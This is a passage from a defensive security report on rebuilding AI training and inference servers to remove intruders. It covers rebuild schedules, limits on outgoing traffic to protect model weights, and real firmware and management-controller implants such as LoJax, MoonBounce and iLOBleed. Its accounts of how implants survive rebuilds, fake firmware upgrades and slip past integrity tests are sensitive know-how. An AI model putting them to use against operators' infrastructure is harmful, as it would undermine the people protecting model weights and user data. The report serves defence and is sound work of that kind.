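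Alternatively, the operator can save a checkpoint once a week, stop the job and rebuild everything. A two-hour stop each week would take 1.2% of the time. At the public cloud prices that Lao and colleagues cite, 16,000 GPUs rent for $1.44 million a day, so each stop would use about $120,000 of computing. No foothold on a host's disk would last more than a week. If the operator wiped all the training hosts before any rejoined the network, the intruder could not use one to retake another.

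Rebuilding 2,048 hosts at once puts a heavy load on the provisioning system. Sending each host a 20-gigabyte image within half an hour would take about 180 gigabits per second. Some hosts will also fail to come back. Even if each has a 99.9% chance of passing its tests on time, the chance that all 2,048 do is only 13%, so the operator needs a few spare hosts to avoid a longer stop. A faulty image would disable the entire cluster.

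A rolling rebuild avoids that risk because a bad image reaches only a few hosts before someone notices. On a 14-day cycle, the operator rebuilds about 146 hosts a day. If each rebuild takes two hours, about 12 hosts are out at any time, so 12 spares would keep the job at full size. Swapping 12 hosts every two hours means 168 swaps per cycle. If each swap pauses the job for 20 seconds, as in Lao and colleagues' system, the job loses 0.3% of its time. They tested that system on a much smaller cluster, but they argue that the pause should barely grow with cluster size.

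With ordinary 10-minute restarts, the same 168 swaps would take 8.3% of the time. Using the 45 larger groups from the earlier calculation, and keeping 46 spares, would reduce the loss to 2.2%. Stopping the whole cluster once every 14 days would lose only 0.6%. A rolling rebuild doesn't save machine time, because each host is still out for two hours per cycle and every swap adds a pause. Rolling rebuilds make most sense when the developer already has fast swapping and keeps enough spares for failures.

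The remaining schedule replaces hosts when the job stops because of a failure. The operator would keep a batch of fresh hosts ready and swap them in each time. According to Wan and colleagues, ByteDance handles changes to its training code in a similar way: engineers apply urgent fixes at once but hold other changes until the next failure, or until a limit such as 24 hours has passed. At 7.8 failures a day, covering the cluster in 14 days means replacing about 19 hosts per failure. The job has already stopped, so the extra swaps should add little delay if the spares are fully prepared.

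Failures don't arrive at even intervals, though. If they are random, the next one has a 48% chance of coming within two hours, before the 19 hosts just removed are ready to use again. Keeping 38 spares reduces the chance of running short to about 14%. The operator should always replace the hosts that have gone longest without a rebuild, so that a full cycle nearly always takes between 11 and 17 days. If the operator chose hosts at random instead, about 37% would still be waiting for a rebuild after 14 days.

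This schedule works less well as hardware improves, because failures become rarer and each batch has to be larger. At the newer rate of 2.3 failures a day per 1,000 servers, each batch would grow to about 31 hosts. On a 60-host cluster that fails once a week, each batch would be 30 hosts, half the cluster. ByteDance's code updates deliberately leave the machines and their software environments in place, partly because new machines can bring new faults that engineers may confuse with faults in the new code. Bringing in 19 hosts at every failure would make that confusion more likely unless each host had first passed a realistic test.

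| Schedule | Training time lost | Spare hosts for rebuilding | Average life of a foothold | Longest life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a 54-day run only | None | None | 27 days | 54 days |
| Full stop every week | 1.2% | A few | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| Rolling over 14 days, 20-second swaps | 0.3% | 12 | 7 days | 14 days |
| Rolling over 14 days, 10-minute restarts | 2.2% | 46 | 7 days | 14 days |
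| At failures, oldest hosts first | Very little | 19 to 38 | About 7 days | Usually under 17 days |

The lifetimes in the table apply to an intruder who is on a single host and doesn't return. In the last three rows, rebuilt hosts run alongside hosts that haven't been rebuilt yet, so an intruder who can spread may retake the rebuilt ones, as the earlier fleet calculation showed. The weekly stop largely avoids this, but only within the group of hosts that the operator rebuilds. The servers that assign jobs and store data need their own place in the schedule. Under every schedule, the job restarts from the same stored code and checkpoints, which an intruder may have altered.

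None of these intervals is short enough to prevent a quick theft of the weights, which may take less than a day.

### If the developer doesn't rebuild during the run

Some developers will decide that even 1% of a large run is too much, or that changing hosts mid-run is too risky. They can still rebuild every server, including the spares, before the run starts. Otherwise, a spare that replaces a failed host weeks later could bring an old foothold into a clean cluster.

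Strict limits on outgoing traffic probably do the most to protect the weights. Training hosts exchange huge amounts of data with one another but need to send very little outside. If their combined outgoing traffic stayed below 1.7 megabits per second, copying one terabyte would take longer than the 54-day run. Logs and measurements may exceed that limit, so the operator could send them to a fixed collection server inside the data centre and limit only the traffic that goes beyond that server.

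Restarting hosts without rebuilding them clears any foothold that exists only in memory, and it helps more if the hosts use an immutable operating system that checks its own disk. The job's programs already restart after most failures, but the operating system may keep running for weeks. If restarting every host once a day makes a stop 10 minutes longer, the job loses 0.7% of its time. An intruder may have copied credentials before the restart, and having them expire within hours limits what the intruder can do with them.

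Failed hosts provide a regular sample for inspection. In a run like Llama 3's, hardware faults might take about six hosts out of service each day. Before repairing one, the operator can compare its disk with the known-good image. If an intruder held 20 of the 2,048 hosts, and failures struck hosts at random, these comparisons would have about an 83% chance of finding at least one compromised host within a month. If the intruder held only one host, the chance of finding it during the whole run would be about 15%.

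Developers can also check that servers are calculating correctly. Faulty chips sometimes produce wrong numbers without an error message. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this general kind to seven hosts. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. Meta now runs an identical piece of training several times on suspect hosts and checks that the resulting checkpoints match exactly. ByteDance runs a similar test across its machines.

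These tests look for broken hardware, but they could also expose an intruder who is altering a host's results. However, the intruder might recognise the test and behave normally until it finishes. It would be harder to evade a check that repeats a few randomly chosen steps from the real run on a different, freshly rebuilt host and compares the results, because the altered numbers would already be recorded. The comparison works only if the training software gives exactly the same result every time, which can mean turning off some of its fastest methods.

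## Rebuilding servers that answer users around the clock

A chatbot has to answer users at any hour, but its servers are much easier to rebuild than training hosts. Each server, or small group of servers, holds a complete copy of the model and answers requests without waiting for the others. The copies are interchangeable, so the operator can start a new one and send requests to it before taking an old one out of service. Users shouldn't notice the change unless too few copies remain or the old server stops partway through an answer.

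### Replacing one model server

The operator starts with a clean host that has the known-good image. The host must then start the serving software and load the model, which takes much longer than starting an ordinary web server. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports measured startup times of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those with about 70 billion and 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion.

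Loading the weights may be a small part of a server's startup time. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, timed vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, as it started a 7-billion-parameter model from a local drive. Of the 74.3 seconds this took, loading the weights took 6.9 and compiling the model for the GPU took 24.4. Most of the rest was spent starting programs and working out how much memory the model needed. *Tangram* (2025) found that loading took longest, but in a test system that had already shortened the other stages. A freshly wiped host must also fetch the weights over the network, which takes about 13 minutes per terabyte at 10 gigabits per second, or 80 seconds at 100.

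Kim and colleagues cut start times for models of up to 14 billion parameters from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 by having one server compile the model and put the result in memory that the others can read. If an intruder controlled the compiling server, every server that started the model later, including a rebuilt one, would run the intruder's code. An operator could instead compile each model on a clean machine and sign the result. Checking the result should be fairly easy, because when two servers compiled the same model separately, their files differed only in a few bytes that recorded timings.

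Before the new server receives any traffic, the operator sends it a set of fixed prompts and checks the answers, since a server can pass a health check and still produce nonsense. The router then sends it a small share of real requests, and later a full share.

The old server begins to drain only at this point. NVIDIA's *Graceful Shutdown* describes how this works in Dynamo, the company's software for running models on many servers. The old server removes itself from the router's list, keeps accepting requests for five seconds in case some are already on their way, and then finishes the answers it has started. Dynamo allows up to 15 minutes for this, but Kubernetes kills the server's container after 60 seconds by default, so an operator whose model writes long answers has to raise the Kubernetes limit. Dynamo can also retry an interrupted answer on another server if the operator has turned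 this on.

Once the old server is empty, the operator wipes and rebuilds it, and it becomes the clean host for the next replacement.

### Models spread over several hosts

Each copy of the largest models needs several hosts, which depend on one another much as training hosts do. Kubernetes users can manage these groups of hosts with an add-on called LeaderWorkerSet. According to its *Failure Handling and Restart Policies*, LeaderWorkerSet by default deletes and recreates the whole group if one member fails or restarts.

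It is best to rebuild all the hosts in a group together. Suppose a group has four hosts and no spares, and each rebuild takes 30 minutes. Rebuilding the hosts one after another would stop the group for two hours, compared with half an hour if they were all rebuilt at once.

The default settings in LeaderWorkerSet's *Rollout Strategy* replace one group at a time without creating an extra group. A service with four groups would lose a quarter of its capacity during each replacement, unless the operator sets aside enough hosts for a fifth group and changes the settings to create it.

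A rollout can also stall when the cluster has no spare capacity. In an example from LeaderWorkerSet, an operator with eight GPUs replaces one eight-GPU group with two four-GPU groups in a single update. The software won't delete the old group until a new one is ready, but no new group can start while the old one holds all the GPUs. Operators who combine a rebuild with this kind of change should make the change in two steps. They also need an alarm for stalled rollouts, which leave old hosts in service past their rebuild date.

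Some services use one kind of server to read the prompt and another to write the answer. NVIDIA's *Rolling Updates* warns that while multi-host groups are being replaced, a new server of one kind may pass work to an old server of the other, which can cause errors if their versions are incompatible.

### Conversations and agents in progress

As a model reads a conversation, it computes intermediate results that it will need again for the next reply. Servers keep these results for a while so that they don't have to process the whole conversation each time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, stores them on individual machines and charges customers a tenth or less of the normal price for input it has already processed. Customers can pay to have the results kept for at least 30 minutes or at least 12 hours.

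Wiping a machine destroys these stored results but not the conversation, because the customer's next request contains the text again. Another server has to process it from the beginning, so the reply starts later and uses more computing. If the operator rebuilds each machine daily, a result stored for 30 minutes has about a 2% chance of being wiped before it expires, and one stored for 12 hours has a 50% chance. Weekly rebuilds reduce these figures to 0.3% and 7%. OpenAI guarantees the lower price for the chosen lifetime even if the results are gone, so the company would pay for the extra computing.

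To keep the results longer, Microsoft moves them from memory to storage attached to the GPU machines, where they can stay for up to 24 hours. A rebuild that wipes only the operating-system drives could leave this information about users' conversations behind.

AI agents, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, are harder to move because they may have programs running and files half written. In a service that AWS offers for agents, each session gets its own small virtual machine for up to eight hours. AWS then destroys the virtual machine and clears its memory, which removes an intruder's foothold inside it but not one on the host underneath. InfoQ (2026) describes a newer option for sessions of up to 14 days, which suits agents that need GPUs or a lot of memory. If an operator that rebuilds hosts weekly waited for such a session to finish, the host could go three weeks without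 a rebuild.

The operator can avoid this by setting a deadline, after which the agent saves its work outside the host and resumes on another. Keeping long sessions on a separate group of hosts also lets the rest of the fleet drain quickly.

### How many hosts are out at a time

If an operator rebuilds $N$ hosts every $T$ hours and each is out of service for $d$ hours, the average number out at any moment is

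$$\frac{Nd}{T}.$$

With 1,000 hosts and 30-minute rebuilds, rebuilding every host daily takes about 21 hosts out of service at a time, and rebuilding weekly takes about 3. The 30 minutes has to cover installing the image, loading the model and testing it, so if slow loading lengthens the rebuild, these numbers rise in proportion. The table also shows the effect of rebuilding only during the eight quietest hours of each day.

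| Time each host is out | Daily, around the clock | Daily, quiet hours only | Weekly, around the clock | Weekly, quiet hours only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 21 hosts | 63 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 125 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 hours | 83 | 250 | 12 | 36 |

Suppose the service needs 960 of its 1,000 hosts at the busiest time of day. Rebuilding each host daily, at 30 minutes per rebuild, would use 21 of the 40 spare hosts and leave 19 to cover failures. If a larger model doubled the rebuild time to an hour, the service would be two hosts short before anything failed. If demand instead rose to 990 hosts, it would be 11 short. Requests would then queue, and users would see slower answers.

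Rebuilding only at night avoids peak user demand but requires more network bandwidth. If 1,000 hosts each fetch one terabyte of model weights, daily rebuilds need an average of about 93 gigabits per second when spread over 24 hours, or 278 when done within eight.

Waiting for long agent sessions to finish can use far more capacity than the rebuilds. If sessions last eight hours and start evenly through the day, a host that stops accepting new ones empties gradually and loses about four hours of capacity before its rebuild begins. For 1,000 hosts, the waiting and the 30-minute rebuilds would together use the equivalent of 188 hosts on a daily schedule and 27 on a weekly one. A weekly schedule, or a shorter deadline for sessions, is much more practical.

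### Node lifetimes in the cloud

Cloud customers can have the provider replace their nodes automatically. The nodes are usually virtual machines, so replacing one doesn't rebuild the physical host it runs on. The provider is responsible for rebuilding the host.

According to AWS's *Automate cluster infrastructure with EKS Auto Mode*, customers can shorten the 21-day limit mentioned earlier, and the service supports GPU nodes. Many nodes will be younger than 21 days anyway. AWS sometimes releases a new image every week, and customers can choose the hours when nodes move to it, according to AWS re:Post's *EKS Auto Mode and maintenance window for "Drifted" nodes*. Google Cloud replaces all Flex-start nodes, which are meant for customers who have trouble getting GPUs, within seven days of a change to the nodes' configuration.

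For ordinary nodes, Google Cloud by default creates a new node, waits until it is ready, and then drains the old one for up to an hour. The replacement doesn't start unless there is spare capacity. Customers can remove the old node first, but Google advises this only for reserved capacity when machines are scarce, because otherwise another customer could take the freed machine. A third method, blue-green, creates a complete second set of nodes before draining the first, but few operators with 1,000 GPU hosts could find 1,000 more. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Inference now supports rolling update for inference component endpoints* (2025) announced batch-by-batch replacement for a model-serving product that had previously needed twice its usual number of machines during an update.

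AWS's service uses Karpenter, an open-source program that adds and removes nodes in Kubernetes clusters. Karpenter's *Disruption* describes two kinds of replacement. When a node's settings are out of date, Karpenter normally starts the new node first and by default replaces no more than 10% of the nodes at once. When a node reaches its maximum age, 30 days by default, Karpenter begins draining it immediately, without waiting for a replacement to be ready or applying the 10% limit.

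An operator who starts 500 nodes in one afternoon could therefore see them all begin draining in a single afternoon 30 days later. Giving groups of nodes different maximum ages prevents this. Microsoft says the limit does cover the replacement of expired nodes in its own Karpenter-based service, so operators should check which rule applies to them.

A node can outlast its maximum age. Applications can carry a label that marks them as not to be disturbed, and one such application can hold up a drain indefinitely. Karpenter's documentation recommends also setting a time limit on draining. The longest a node can last is then its maximum age plus that time limit.

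### When the new image is faulty

Starting the new server first gives some protection against a faulty image, because if the new server never becomes ready, the old one keeps working and the rollout stops. But GPU nodes often use every machine in a reserved block, so Karpenter can't start a replacement until it removes an old node. Version 1.15 has an experimental setting that lets it remove the old node first. The Karpenter project warns that failed replacements then don't stop the rollout, because the rollout limit covers only nodes being removed, not nodes that are missing.

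An operator that rebuilds 1,000 hosts every day replaces about 42 an hour. If a faulty image went out at midnight and nobody noticed until eight in the morning, about 333 hosts would be out of service. A service with 40 spares would run short in less than an hour. Karpenter stops repairing nodes when more than 20% of a group are unhealthy, but this rule covers only repairs, and a 20% threshold would be far too late for a service with 40 spares.

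The rollout should stop automatically after a few failures. The operator can try each image on perhaps five hosts, wait an hour, and continue only if those hosts are answering correctly. AWS's *Use rolling deployments* describes a similar process with batches of 5% to 50% of the fleet. AWS monitors each batch for a set time and returns all traffic to the old fleet if an alarm goes off. According to AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring*, this rollback works only if the customer has set up alarms. NVIDIA lists updating some of the servers, then pausing to observe them, as future work for Dynamo.

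With the blue-green method, Google Cloud keeps the old nodes for an hour by default, and for up to seven days, so that customers can return to them. Returning to them would also bring back any foothold an intruder had there. When a rebuild is meant to remove intruders, wiping the hosts and installing the previous image is safer.

### Replacing a web shop's servers under load

Bardas and colleagues measured how much frequently replacing servers disrupts a running service. Their system, MTD CBITS, sets up a new virtual server, reconfigures dependent servers to use it, and then removes the old one. They tested it on a web shop with load balancers, web servers, a main database with several copies, a message queue and servers for background jobs.

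In each run, a program sent the shop 150,000 requests over 70 connections, and each request read 50 database entries. The researchers carried out one replacement per run and averaged the results of 20 runs.

| Servers replaced | Average response time | Failed requests per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.408 seconds | 0 |
| One web server | 0.425 seconds | 1.5 |
| All web servers | 0.424 seconds | 43 |
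| One database copy | 0.426 seconds | 588 |
| All database copies | 0.439 seconds | 914 (0.61%) |

The requests failed while other servers, still handling traffic, were connecting to the new ones. Bardas and colleagues describe the effect on performance as negligible and mostly not statistically significant. That is fair for response times, which varied a lot between runs. Replacing the database copies clearly caused the failures, since there were none without a replacement, but they would matter little on a slower schedule. With one replacement a day at the same load, 914 failures would be about 0.006% of requests.

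The researchers also replayed real Wikipedia traffic from September 2007 against a copy of the site. Replacing all three of its web servers caused an average of three more errors in about 4,150 requests. Replacing one server made no difference on average, if one unusually bad run is left out.

In the staggering calculation mentioned earlier, the operator replaces one server every 10 minutes and the other two every 11 minutes, for a total of 407 replacements a day. These interrupt the attacker either 262 or 381 times, depending only on the starting times, because replacements at the same moment cause only one interruption. The researchers did not test this calculation with real attacks.

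If all three cycles start together, the two 11-minute servers always change at the same moment, which wastes 131 replacements. The 10-minute server changes with them every 110 minutes, which wastes 14 more. Starting the cycles at different minutes almost eliminates these overlaps. The researchers removed the rest by also slowing the 10-minute server to 11 minutes, so 393 replacements gave 393 interruptions. With start times of 0, 4 and 7 minutes, the attacker never had more than 4 minutes without an interruption, compared with 10 minutes when all the cycles started together.

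The same idea works on slower schedules. If an attack has to pass through a gateway, a model server and a database server, and the operator rebuilds all three at midnight each day, the attacker has 24 hours between interruptions. Rebuilding them in turn, eight hours apart, cuts this to eight hours without adding any rebuilds.

These results come from a test cloud of only 14 machines running Icehouse, a version of OpenStack from 2014. None of the servers ran a language model. The shop test only read from the database, so it doesn't show what happens to a customer's order during a replacement. The system didn't check the old data volumes before attaching them to the new servers. Bardas and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder could hide a backdoor in those volumes, and they rely on other tools to detect it. They also assume that nobody has compromised the controller that orders the replacements.

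### Parts that often escape replacement

Automatic node replacement covers the machines that run the model but may leave out other parts of the serving system. AWS's *Security considerations for Amazon EKS Auto Mode* notes that the service automates routine tasks for load balancers but doesn't manage them, and that it doesn't fully manage storage volumes that outlast a node. AWS runs the cluster's control servers separately, so the 21-day limit on a node's lifetime doesn't apply to them. In NVIDIA's Dynamo, changing the model servers doesn't trigger replacement of the front-end servers that receive users' requests.

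Gateways should be near the top of the rebuild schedule. An intruder on a gateway can read users' prompts and the model's answers, and may be able to copy the keys customers use to log in. Gateways usually store little, so the operator can replace them as easily as web servers. They need no GPUs, so keeping a few spares is cheap.

Database servers take more care to rebuild. The operator can rebuild the servers that hold copies of the database one at a time, letting each copy catch up with the main database, then make one of these copies the main database and rebuild the old main server. This cleans the servers' operating systems but not the data, so any harmful instructions stored in the database remain.

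A Kubernetes cluster usually has three or five control servers, each with a copy of the cluster's stored instructions. A cluster with three keeps working when one is missing, so the operator can rebuild them one at a time, waiting for each to rejoin. The rebuilt server copies the stored instructions from the others, including any that an intruder has added. An operator who runs the cluster on their own hardware has to schedule these rebuilds, while a customer of a managed service has to ask the provider how often it does them.

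## Implants in firmware, management controllers and network cards

The rebuild schedules described so far wipe a server's disks but not the separate chips that hold its firmware, so an implant on one of those chips can survive any number of rebuilds. Investigators have found a few such implants in real attacks, and researchers, who had spare hardware and did not need to avoid detection, have demonstrated many more in laboratories.

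An implant that survives the wipe still needs a way to affect the new operating system. Boot firmware runs first, so it can change the operating system while it loads. A BMC or a network card runs alongside the operating system and may be able to read and alter the host's memory. A BMC can also type commands as if someone were at the keyboard.

### Boot firmware

The first publicly documented boot-firmware implant from a real attack reused an idea from LoJack, a legitimate program for tracking stolen laptops. LoJack had a module in the boot firmware that reinstalled the program if a thief wiped the disk. *LoJax* (2018), a report by the security company ESET, describes a malicious version built by a group called Sednit, or Fancy Bear. The group used it mostly against governments in the Balkans and in central and eastern Europe.

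When an infected computer starts, its firmware loads the malicious module along with the legitimate ones. Just before Windows starts, the module writes two files to the Windows disk and changes a setting so that Windows runs one of them early in startup. That program sets up the other as a permanent background service and then restores the setting, which leaves little for a user to notice. The service contacts the intruders' server and can download more malware.

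A disk rebuild deletes both files, but the implant restores them at the next boot. In the earlier re-entry formula, this reduces the delay before the intruder returns to perhaps a minute. The intruder would then hold the machine 99.99% of the time with weekly rebuilds and 98% with hourly ones.

ESET confirmed that at least one computer had the module in its firmware. It thinks most victims received only the background program, and that the intruders added the firmware module when the target was important enough and the hardware allowed it. Their installation tool worked only if the computer had an old chipset or the manufacturer had misconfigured the firmware chip's write protection. Secure boot would not have stopped them, because they had changed the firmware that carries out its checks. A check built into the processor hardware, such as Intel's Boot Guard, would have prevented the altered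 computer from starting.

LoJax left files on the disk, so comparing the disk with a known-good image would have revealed it. A later implant, MoonBounce, writes nothing to the disk. Kaspersky, the Russian security company that found it in 2021, attributes it with medium to high confidence to APT41, a Chinese-speaking group. The intruders modified a module that the firmware already ran early in start-up, instead of adding a new one. The modified code changes the next program in memory as it loads, and that program changes the one after it, until a malicious driver is running inside the Windows kernel. The driver inserts malware into an ordinary system process, and that malware then tries to download more.

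Kaspersky found MoonBounce on a single machine and could not determine how it got there. Several other machines on the same network had ordinary malware from the same group. The group could write a sophisticated firmware implant but apparently relied on simpler malware for most of its work.

MoonBounce was the third publicly known implant of its kind, after LoJax and MosaicRegressor. Kaspersky described MosaicRegressor in 2020 and a fourth implant, CosmicStrand, in 2022. CosmicStrand infected PCs with older consumer motherboards.

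Other malware that runs before the operating system is easier to remove because it alters the boot loader, which is on a small partition of the disk. Kaspersky notes that reformatting the disk and reinstalling typically eliminates it. An operator only has to make sure the rebuild rewrites that partition too. BlackLotus, which criminals advertised from 2022 for about $5,000, is of this type and could get past secure boot.

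All of these implants attack Windows, and AI servers usually run Linux, so an intruder would need different code. But boot firmware has just as much control over a Linux server. It can alter the kernel while it loads, including the part that checks the disk with dm-verity.

### What a management controller can do to its host

A BMC implant does not need to touch the boot firmware or the disk. *Lights Out*, HD Moore's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, lists what an administrator can control with one BMC login, including the host's keyboard and screen, power switch, firmware updates and choice of boot disk. An intruder who controls the BMC has the same powers, and could wait for a rebuild to finish, then use them to install a new foothold.

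Some servers give the BMC even more direct access to the host. On certain Dell servers, according to Moore, the BMC supplies small virtual disks at start-up, and the host's processor runs programs from them before any operating system loads. On one generation of HPE servers, the BMC can read and write a 16-megabyte area of the host's memory, and the host's operating system can't see it doing so.

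The host can also send commands to the BMC, which matters more for a rebuild schedule. An administrator on the host can usually do this over an internal channel without a password, and on some systems the commands can create a BMC account or replace the BMC's firmware. An intruder who controls a host for an hour before its scheduled rebuild may therefore have time to move into the BMC. Signature checks on new firmware should limit what they can install there, though researchers have found ways to bypass Supermicro's checks.

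The internal channel stays open even if the BMC's network cable is unplugged. The BMC may not have its own cable, because many servers let it share the host's network port. Sharing the port puts the BMC on the same network as the host, even if the operator's diagrams show a separate one.

### iLOBleed

The best-documented BMC implant from real attacks is iLOBleed. It infected Integrated Lights-Out (iLO), the BMC in HPE's servers. Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, published its findings in December 2021 after investigating several incidents at Iranian organisations. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021) dates the first incident to 2020.

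The intruders added a malicious module to the iLO firmware. The module gave them full control of the server and survived any reinstallation of its operating system. A real firmware upgrade would have overwritten it, so the malware blocked upgrades and faked them.

SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* reports that when an administrator started a firmware upgrade, the malware produced the expected messages and log entries. The web console showed the new version number even though the BMC was still running the old firmware. Three years later, malware on the Ivanti appliances described earlier faked upgrades in much the same way.

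The intruders overlooked that HPE had redesigned the iLO login page between versions, and the malware kept showing the old design. *The iLOBleed Implant*, by Eclypsium, which sells firmware security tools, reproduces an example in which the page displays version 2.55 but looks like version 2.30. Amnpardaz warned that the intruders could easily fix this.

When Amnpardaz found the malware, the intruders were using it to wipe the servers' disks. They had set it to repeat the wipe at intervals, so it would have wiped a server again after an administrator reinstalled the operating system. Amnpardaz suggested that the intruders intended this. It also thought that using such expensive malware to destroy data was a blatant mistake, because that made discovery much more likely.

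Nobody has established how the intruders first got into the controllers. They could have come through the iLO's own network port or from the host's operating system. A customer posted HPE's answer in *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a discussion on the company's support forum. HPE said that the attack used a flaw it had patched in 2017, told customers to install that update, and said that its newer iLO 5 was not affected.

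A forum member who said they worked for Amnpardaz replied that this advice could leave people exposed. If a controller was already infected, the malware would fake the recommended upgrade. If the controller was clean and up to date, an intruder could install an older, vulnerable version and attack that. iLO 5 had a setting to prevent such downgrades, but customers had to turn it on, and older models had no equivalent. The forum member also said Amnpardaz had seen attacks on fully patched servers of several generations, although it had found the lasting implant only in iLO 4.

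HPE was probably right about the flaw, but its advice suited only clean servers, because a patch stops an intruder from getting in the same way again but does not show whether one is already there.

Public knowledge of iLOBleed comes almost entirely from Amnpardaz, which did not name the victims but released a free tool for reading and checking iLO firmware. There were many potential targets. Eclypsium found 7,799 iLO controllers on the public internet, 5,126 of them iLO 4. At least 44 showed signs of ransomware on their login pages. Hulshof's *DIVD-2021-00039* describes how a Dutch group of security researchers searched for exposed controllers and sent their owners two rounds of warnings in early 2022.

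### The MegaRAC flaw

HPE writes its own BMC software, but many other manufacturers buy MegaRAC from AMI, an American company, so one mistake in MegaRAC can affect servers of many brands. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, that let someone take control of a MegaRAC controller over the network without logging in. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 10.0, the highest possible score.

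On 25 June 2025, CISA added CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in baseboard management controllers (BMCs), to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The deadline for dealing with it was 16 July, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that it was the first BMC flaw on the list.

The listing is good evidence that somebody used the flaw against a real target, but not that they installed an implant, since an intruder can use a BMC to restart a server or watch its screen without changing any firmware.

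Eclypsium's *BMC&C* shows more clearly what such an intruder could do. It describes two similar MegaRAC flaws from 2023, though Eclypsium knew of no attacks that used them. An intruder could watch everything administrators did through the BMC's remote screen, install altered boot firmware, or move from one BMC to the next across the management network. The intruder could also switch a server off every few seconds and lock the administrators out. In separate research that Eclypsium cites, malicious BMC software permanently destroyed two processors by raising their voltage.

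Eclypsium adds that an implant that keeps shutting a server down is very hard to tell from a hardware fault. It would be especially hard to notice during AI training. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped about eight times a day, mostly because of faulty hardware, so one more failure every few days would attract little attention. An operator could look for BMCs whose servers keep failing after technicians have replaced the suspect parts.

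### Moore's 2026 study

Moore helped to publicise basic weaknesses in BMCs in 2013, and returned to the subject in 2026 to see what had changed. He has a commercial interest in it because he now runs runZero, which sells software for finding devices on networks. His study combined a search for new flaws in the manufacturers' firmware with a scan to count how many controllers had them.

For the first part, Moore collected 282 versions of firmware from 40 manufacturers. Language models did much of the work of unpacking the files, reading the code and suggesting possible flaws. The models then tried to disprove each suggestion and ruled out most of them. Moore tested the remaining ones in simulation where possible, and some on nine real servers.

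runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* reports 123 confirmed findings, of which Moore rated nine critical and 14 high. Moore drafted 35 advisories for eight manufacturers. The research names HPE, Dell, Supermicro, AMI and others among those affected, but withholds the details until the manufacturers have had time to respond.

The models processed 38 billion tokens (pieces of text) in about a month. Nearly all of this was text they were rereading, and they wrote only 161 million tokens. At a plausible price of 50 cents per million tokens of repeated text, the reading would cost about $19,000, which a government or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford. But the models still needed an expert to direct and check them. In one test, Moore gave eight models the same piece of HPE code, which had 12 known entries to find. All eight found six of the entries, but the two hardest were each found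 by only one model.

For the scan, Moore counted devices for remote management on the public internet and in a sample of company networks. Most were BMCs.

| | Public internet | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices counted | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Easy to take over without a login, using flaws known before | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Easy to take over without a login, with the new flaws added | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
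| Disclose data that helps an intruder guess a password | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

Excluding decoys, about 29% of devices on the public internet were easy to take over, the same share as inside companies. About 22% of the internet devices were decoys that security researchers had set up to attract attackers. Moore left them in the total but did not test them for flaws, which is most of the reason the public internet looks somewhat safer than company networks.

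Moore gave slightly different totals for the study in a second talk that month. Counting weak and default passwords as well, he said the share of devices that were easy targets rose from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% inside companies. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but in both versions well over a tenth of the devices became easy targets because of previously unpublished flaws.

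The last row of the table concerns a weakness in IPMI, an old standard for controlling BMCs. The standard requires a controller to send a value calculated from the password before login, and an intruder can use that value to test password guesses on another machine. Security researchers have known this since 2013. Moore found the weakness in 59% of the internet devices that answered IPMI requests. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate count, about two-thirds of 36,872 exposed controllers.

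Most of the 123 findings require a valid login, but logins are often easy to get. Moore found that 694 HPE controllers at 84 organisations still had their factory passwords.

Taking over a BMC is also easier than leaving a lasting implant in it. Moore combined flaws to gain full control of several controllers, but describes changing their firmware as tough and getting from there into the host as even tougher. On about four generations of one manufacturer's controllers, however, an intruder could hide a program in a backup of the BMC's settings, which the controller did not check properly when restoring it. The program then ran every time the BMC started, and resetting the controller did not remove it. Because the program did not change the firmware, an operator who checked only the firmware would miss it.

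### A rented server and its next customer

Some cloud companies rent out whole physical servers, and many AI developers rent their servers. When one customer leaves, the company cleans the server and rents it to another. In 2018 and 2019, Eclypsium tested whether this cleaning reached the BMC, and named the weakness it found Cloudborne.

The researchers rented a server from SoftLayer, part of IBM's cloud business, and noted its serial number. They confirmed that the BMC had the latest firmware, then installed a copy with one bit changed in a comment, which had no effect on how the BMC worked. They also created an extra administrator account on the BMC. Then they returned the server and kept renting others through a different SoftLayer account until they got the same machine back.

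IBM's cleaning deleted the extra account but left the altered firmware in place. An intruder could have put working malware in the same location. The cleaning also left the BMC's logs and main password unchanged, so a new customer could read traces of what the previous one had done, and a former customer who had learned the password might be able to use it later.

This kind of problem can go unnoticed. IBM had a step to clean the BMC, and that step deleted the account, so an inspector who checked only the list of accounts would have concluded that the cleaning had worked.

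IBM rated the problem low in severity, while Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium had the better argument about the possible harm, since a BMC can control everything on its server. But the researchers made only a harmless change to demonstrate the problem, and they did not report finding anyone else's implant. IBM announced a fix in February 2019, about five months after Eclypsium first reported the problem.

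The boundary between a customer and the BMC can still fail. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in the open-source project's service for physical servers. The flaw let a user with permission to set up a server send commands to its BMC, which only the system's administrators should be able to do. If a cloud company gave its customers that permission, one of them could change the BMC's settings before the next customer got the server. OpenStack's default cleaning doesn't touch firmware, so it might not undo the change.

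### Network cards, accelerators and drives

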